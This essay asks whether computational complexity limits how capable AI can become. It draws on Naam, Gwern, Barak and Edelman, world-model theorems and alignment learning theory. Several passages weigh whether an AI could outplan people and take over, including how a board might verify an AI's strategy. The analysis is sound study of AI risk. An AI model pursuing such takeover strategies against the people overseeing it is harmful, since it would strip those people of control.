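Some writers have concluded from hardness theorems that AI can never become much more capable than people. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, made this argument in the post *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows quickly with the size of the problem. Naam expects designing intelligence to be similar.

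Suppose the difficulty of designing an AI grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the team. Naam calculated that this AI could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure, √2/2, assumes the team could only build an AI at its own level, but in the example it built one at twice that level. Given the same time, the AI could design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, or about 2.8 times as intelligent as the team. Later generations would gain less and less, leveling off at four times the team's intelligence. The corrected result fits Naam's broader point, made in a second post, that progress converges if the difficulty grows fast enough.

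Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not fear for their jobs.

### The eight steps

The writer Gwern Branwen fills in the missing steps of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes. Examples are solving POMDPs, playing Go and proving theorems.
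2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks earns only slightly more reward.
5. Slightly more reward makes little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
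8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. Refuting any one of them would defeat the argument, although AI might still be limited for other reasons.

Myhrvold's own examples of successful AI were chess and Go, which are hard in the sense of step 1. Proving theorems is also on the list. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that this leaves P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

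### Typical cases and approximate answers

The theorems behind steps 1 and 2 mostly concern algorithms that must find an exact answer on every instance. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem, is NP-hard. But Gwern notes that programs have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities exactly, and have come within 0.0474% of the shortest possible distance for a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world. Satisfiability solvers do similarly well on many practical formulas. One planner scheduled airport traffic by solving a formula with 1.46 million variables and 141 million clauses.

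These examples don't automatically carry over to POMDPs, because Lusena and colleagues showed that even approximating a POMDP's solution with a guarantee is hard in the worst case. For POMDPs, the reply to step 2 has to be that many real problems have helpful structure. The success of solvers such as SARSOP supports this.

An agent or its designers can also change the problem. Gwern's example is warehouse robots that navigate by barcode tags on the floor. A robot that reads its position from a tag doesn't have to plan for uncertainty about where it is. The tags can turn a POMDP into something close to an MDP, which a planner can solve in polynomial time if the MDP is written out as a table.

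### More computation and better heuristics

Whether step 3 is true depends on how fast the required computation grows. The table shows how much a millionfold increase in available computation would help.

| Running time grows like | Increase in the size of problem an agent can solve |
|---|---|
| n² | 1,000 times as large |
| n³ | 100 times as large |
| 1.1ⁿ | 145 units larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 units larger |
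| 150ⁿ | Less than 3 units larger |

The last row describes exhaustive planning in a POMDP with 5 actions and 30 observations, where n is the horizon. Step 3 is correct for an agent that plans this way.

Better heuristics can help far more. In the 50-step tree with a single reward, a planner whose heuristic was right 90% of the time at each step needed about 200 tries. If the heuristic were right 99% of the time, 200 tries would be enough for about 520 steps, roughly ten times as many.

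In a passage that Gwern quotes, Scott Aaronson similarly argues that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so it implies nothing about the difference between them. He adds that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

Naam's model also holds computing resources fixed. If computing power instead doubles with each generation of AI, then under the same square law, intelligence also doubles each generation and never levels off. Doubling the hardware each time gets expensive, but the limit then depends on how much hardware an AI can obtain, which can't be derived from complexity theory.

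*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. That seems too strong, because the theorems rule out any general planner that is both fast and reliable on every POMDP, and the table shows why a developer shouldn't expect hardware to make up for weak heuristics. A commenter on the post suggests that combinatorial explosion may still limit intelligence, because finding the best answer eventually requires trying possibilities. The author replies that people design engines and computer chips without trying every possible design.

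### Small advantages

Step 4 fails in many competitive settings. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose Elo rating peaked at about 2,882, with the 2016 program Komodo, rated 3,358. The ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches.

Advantages can also accumulate within one long task. Suppose a project involves 200 decisions and fails if any of them contains a serious mistake. An agent that makes such mistakes 2% of the time succeeds in 1.8% of projects, and one that makes them 1% of the time succeeds in 13%.

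But sometimes step 4 is right. For the tour of 1.9 million cities, a planner with unlimited computing power could shorten the existing route by less than 0.05%. The gain from better planning depends on how close existing plans are to the best possible one, and there is no general theorem about that.

Step 7 doesn't account for how easy it is to copy software. Gwern observes that training one Go champion takes more than 15 years and a search through millions of children. But anyone with AlphaZero's files can copy it to another computer. Even AIs no better than people at any single task could have large effects if there were billions of them.

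### Long-term planning in an unpredictable world

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) makes a stronger case for limits on AI. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they argue that superior intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy, because companies and countries are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. An AI engineer would therefore be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

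If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days. An agent with unlimited computing power would have the same problem because it would still lack information, so the argument doesn't depend on any complexity class.

Barak and Edelman also argue that an ambitious AI would have to compete against people assisted by AIs with short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. If those assistants are as capable as the ambitious AI at every short-term task, it can win only through better long-term planning, where Barak and Edelman expect its advantage to be smallest.

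As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose executives for their experience and connections, and the data cover only the human range of ability. Executives of the largest companies also scored higher than those of the smallest, who were only 0.4 above average, so ability may matter more in the jobs with the most complicated long-term decisions.

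The essay also argues that agents have trouble learning long tasks when the only reward comes at the end. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent finishes a 100-step task 13% of the time. For 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about one in 600 million, so the agent almost never gets a reward to learn from. Intermediate rewards can reduce the problem, as they did for DreamerV3 in *Minecraft*, but somebody has to know which steps to reward.

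The best reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent doesn't have to predict the distant future if it can keep correcting its course. A POMDP policy does this by choosing each action after seeing the latest observation. Gwern quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture by John von Neumann, who expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which nobody can control yet, so the reply also has limits.

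Readers of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none would give it a significant advantage. Another doubted that scientists have only short-term goals. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

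Barak and Edelman assume that a company's board would have to trust an AI's long-term strategy blindly, because the only explanation might be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. But Shamir's theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful computer can prove any true answer to a PSPACE problem to a much weaker one by answering a series of random questions, and that attempts to prove a false answer almost always fail. In principle, the board could use this method to check that a strategy meets a target in an agreed model with a finite horizon. It would still have to judge whether the model was accurate, which is the harder task in a chaotic world.

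Their case against AI takeover therefore depends mostly on how much a strategist gains from predicting far ahead rather than reacting quickly. It does not support Naam's broader conclusion that AI will stay close to human ability.

### General agents contain world models

A narrower claim is that knowing decision theory adds little without knowledge of the domain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this claim by proving that any agent that can achieve a wide enough variety of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

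The environment in the theorem is an MDP without rewards that has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. It sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching certain states in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of an optimal agent.

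Suppose an observer wants to find out how often a robot's move east succeeds. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The robot's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks the more likely goal, so its choice changes as k passes the expected number of successes. If the change comes at about 90, the move succeeds about 90% of the time. The observer can repeat this for every state and action and write down the whole model without looking inside the robot.

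If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error is at most 0.045. At a depth of 10,001, it is at most 0.0045, and even an agent that succeeds 1% as often as an optimal one must have a model accurate to within about 0.04.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 101 is about 0.005, five times P. A fairly capable agent may therefore contain no information about rare transitions, such as the seldom-used rule that a language model left out of its simulator.

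The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy containing any information about the transition probabilities.

They conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If that is right, decision theory cannot replace domain knowledge, but the agent doesn't need that knowledge at the start. Decision theory also covers when to gather information, so it can help the agent learn a model, though the speed of learning is limited by how quickly the agent can interact with its environment.

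There are several objections to applying the theorem to real agents:

- **The competence requirement is strict.** Real agents fail completely at some goals, which makes the error bound meaningless. Richens and colleagues tested this in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.
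- **Real environments are rarely fully observed.** Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, extend the result to POMDPs, but the observer must be able to restart the environment and test the agent repeatedly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers hidden states, and shows that agents with a narrower range of goals already contain a model.
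- **The model may be unused.** The theorem shows that an observer can work out the model from the agent's choices, not that the agent consults it when planning. An earlier version of the paper had the title *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and the newer wording is more accurate.
- **Useful agents may not need to be so general.** *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. A warehouse planner can do well with ten separate demand models and no table of 10²⁰ states.

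### When the knowledge is already there

The theorem also doesn't show that planning adds little once an agent has a model. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find a good policy for any well-defined objective without further data. Where this calculation is feasible, an agent with the model may lack only the general theory.

In the 50-step tree, an agent that follows the 90% guide once succeeds 0.5% of the time. If it can test 1,000 sequences in a simulator and the guide's errors are independent, it succeeds more than 99% of the time.

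Similarly, Gemini lost every game of Connect Four to a standard tree search that used Gemini's own simulator. Gemini already had the domain knowledge it needed, and the tree search won because it added a general planning method.

### Environments built to be hard

Worst-case hardness matters in practice when somebody is trying to make a problem hard. The usual reply to a hardness theorem, that real problems are rarely the worst case, fails in that situation. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a popular sorting method that is usually fast but can take about n² steps to sort n items. For a million items, this is about 50,000 times as many steps as usual. Inputs this bad are very rare by chance, but an attacker who can choose the input can supply one every time and overload a server.

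An opponent can do the same to a planner, as the programs trained to exploit KataGo did. An agent's average performance in a neutral environment may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do against a determined adversary.

Encryption is designed to be hard to break in nearly every case, not just the worst one. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. At 10¹² guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹⁹ years, and greater intelligence would not speed up the guessing. A faster attack might still exist, since no theorem rules one out. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any particular cipher is secure.

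An attacker can often avoid the hard problem. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail to install hidden hardware, tapped private cables between data centers and stole encryption keys. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important parts of a system's security. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly expects that some ciphers would defeat even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would limit it much in practice.

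Computational hardness can therefore protect a system only if its designers block easier ways to attack it. Barak and Edelman suggest that people assisted by short-term AI could greatly expand the use of software with mathematically proven security. This would also help against human attackers.

### Efficiency as a requirement for alignment theory

Hardness theorems may matter more for alignment research than for predicting what AI can do. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) approach alignment as a problem in learning theory in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Pathak (2026) argues in a blog post with the same title that aligned superintelligence requires learning algorithms proven to need only a reasonable amount of data and computation. A theorem about how an ideal agent behaves would be of little use if no computer could run anything like that agent.

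The proofs must also cover environments more complicated than the agent's hypotheses. Most learning theory assumes that the true environment is among those hypotheses. Suppose Alice and Bob are learning to play against each other, and each has a list of strategies the other might use. A strategy that does well against everything on a list may not itself be on that list. If Bob's list includes Alice's strategy, Alice's list may have to omit the strategy Bob uses.

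Kosoy and Pathak study a simple version of this problem, called a robust bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. In the robust version, each hypothesis describes the environment only partly, and an adversary chooses the rest in every round. The agent's regret after T rounds is T × V* minus its expected total reward, where V* is the highest average reward it could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis.

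One polynomial-time algorithm has regret that grows only about as fast as √T, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of ten when the agent plays a hundred times as long. Its developers had first proved a weaker bound that grows like T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it. The algorithm requires the set of possible choices and the set of possible outcomes each to be a ball, and the rewards and constraints to be linear.

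Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), make it NP-hard. Finding the best choice is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Learning must be hard too, because otherwise a planner could find the best choice by running a fast learning algorithm in a simulation of the known environment.

Larger problems are still open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover a wider range of problems, including tabular reinforcement learning, but do not address computing time. Irreversible mistakes add another difficulty. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* explains that a polynomial-time algorithm can approach ideal behavior in the long run if the agent can always recover from its errors. If the agent can't, the post treats how much computation ideal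 behavior requires as an open problem.

Safety may not require such proofs, since today's AI systems work without them. The NP-hardness results are also worst-case, so the replies to Naam apply here. But an engineer can't test an AI in every situation it will meet, and a guarantee is most valuable in the untested situations, where good typical performance is not enough.

Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is computationally hard. An agent that knew the true hypothesis could quickly find the best choice. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn to choose well without being given that hypothesis. In such an environment, the agent lacks domain knowledge because it doesn't have the computing power to infer it from its observations.
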